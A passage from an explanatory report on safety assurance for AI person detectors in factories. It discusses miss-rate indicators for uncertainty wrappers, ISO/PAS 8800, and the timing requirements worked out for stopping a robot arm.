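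The indicator has two weaknesses that would matter for person detection. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never cross the threshold, so belief in the claim would still grow. Images without cones also count as successes. Under the same rule, images of an empty factory hall would count as evidence that a person detector works.

A better indicator for a wrapper would count only cases in which a person was present and compare the misses in each leaf with that leaf's bound. If the bound is 0.92%, the detector should miss no more than about nine of 1,000 people on average. If the cases are independent, 25 misses in 1,000 would be strong evidence that the bound no longer holds.

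As with CUBICS, counting misses in operation requires a separate source of information about what was actually there. In the cone example, the simulator provided the true positions. A factory could use a light barrier at the entrance to the monitored area or have people label recordings. Even then, the indicator would reveal a problem only after misses had occurred, so the vehicle would still need safeguards that do not depend on the detector.

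### ISO/PAS 8800 and industrial person detection

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles, but Fraunhofer IKS has applied the document's development process to factories. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a detector that stops a fixed robot arm when a worker comes near. Factories currently protect workers with cages, light barriers or low robot speeds, which restrict how closely people and robots can work together.

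The process starts with safety requirements, followed by collecting data, choosing and designing the model, evaluating its performance and reducing the remaining risks. Developers repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. After deployment, they add what they learn from operation and reassess the remaining uncertainties. A wrapper could help with the evaluation by showing where the detector makes most of its errors, and it could reduce risk by stopping the arm when the uncertainty is too high.

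Kurzidem and colleagues' main requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker must be improbable. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the detection model from this at the start, and recommend refining them as development progresses. They also argue that the safety argument needs qualitative evidence, because tests provide only limited quantitative evidence about a complex model.

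The use case makes some errors more serious than others. The arm keeps moving when a driverless transport vehicle approaches, because a collision between the two machines would not endanger anyone. If the detector mistakes a worker for such a vehicle, the arm will not stop, even though the detector has reported an object in the right place. The miss rate must therefore count these misclassifications.

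The conditions of use also determine how quickly the detector must respond. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and allow 2 m/s for moving arms and legs. Suppose the monitored area begins 2 metres from the robot's reach and the arm needs half a second to stop. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the detector must find the worker within the first 1.2 metres, or 0.75 seconds. At ten images per second, it gets about seven images of the worker. The safety argument must bound the probability that the detector misses the worker in all seven.

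Industrial standards offer little help with such bounds. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, ISO 12100 and related machine-safety standards hold AI to the same safety requirements as conventional software, but give little guidance on suitable models, tests or safeguards. A more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote.

The robot-arm project documents how an industrial application can be developed, but it reports no error rate from regular operation, and the paper leaves the details of monitoring after deployment to other work. The platooning study had a co-author from the car supplier Bosch, but its results all come from simulation. Neither study shows how often a person detector with an uncertainty wrapper misses workers in a real factory.
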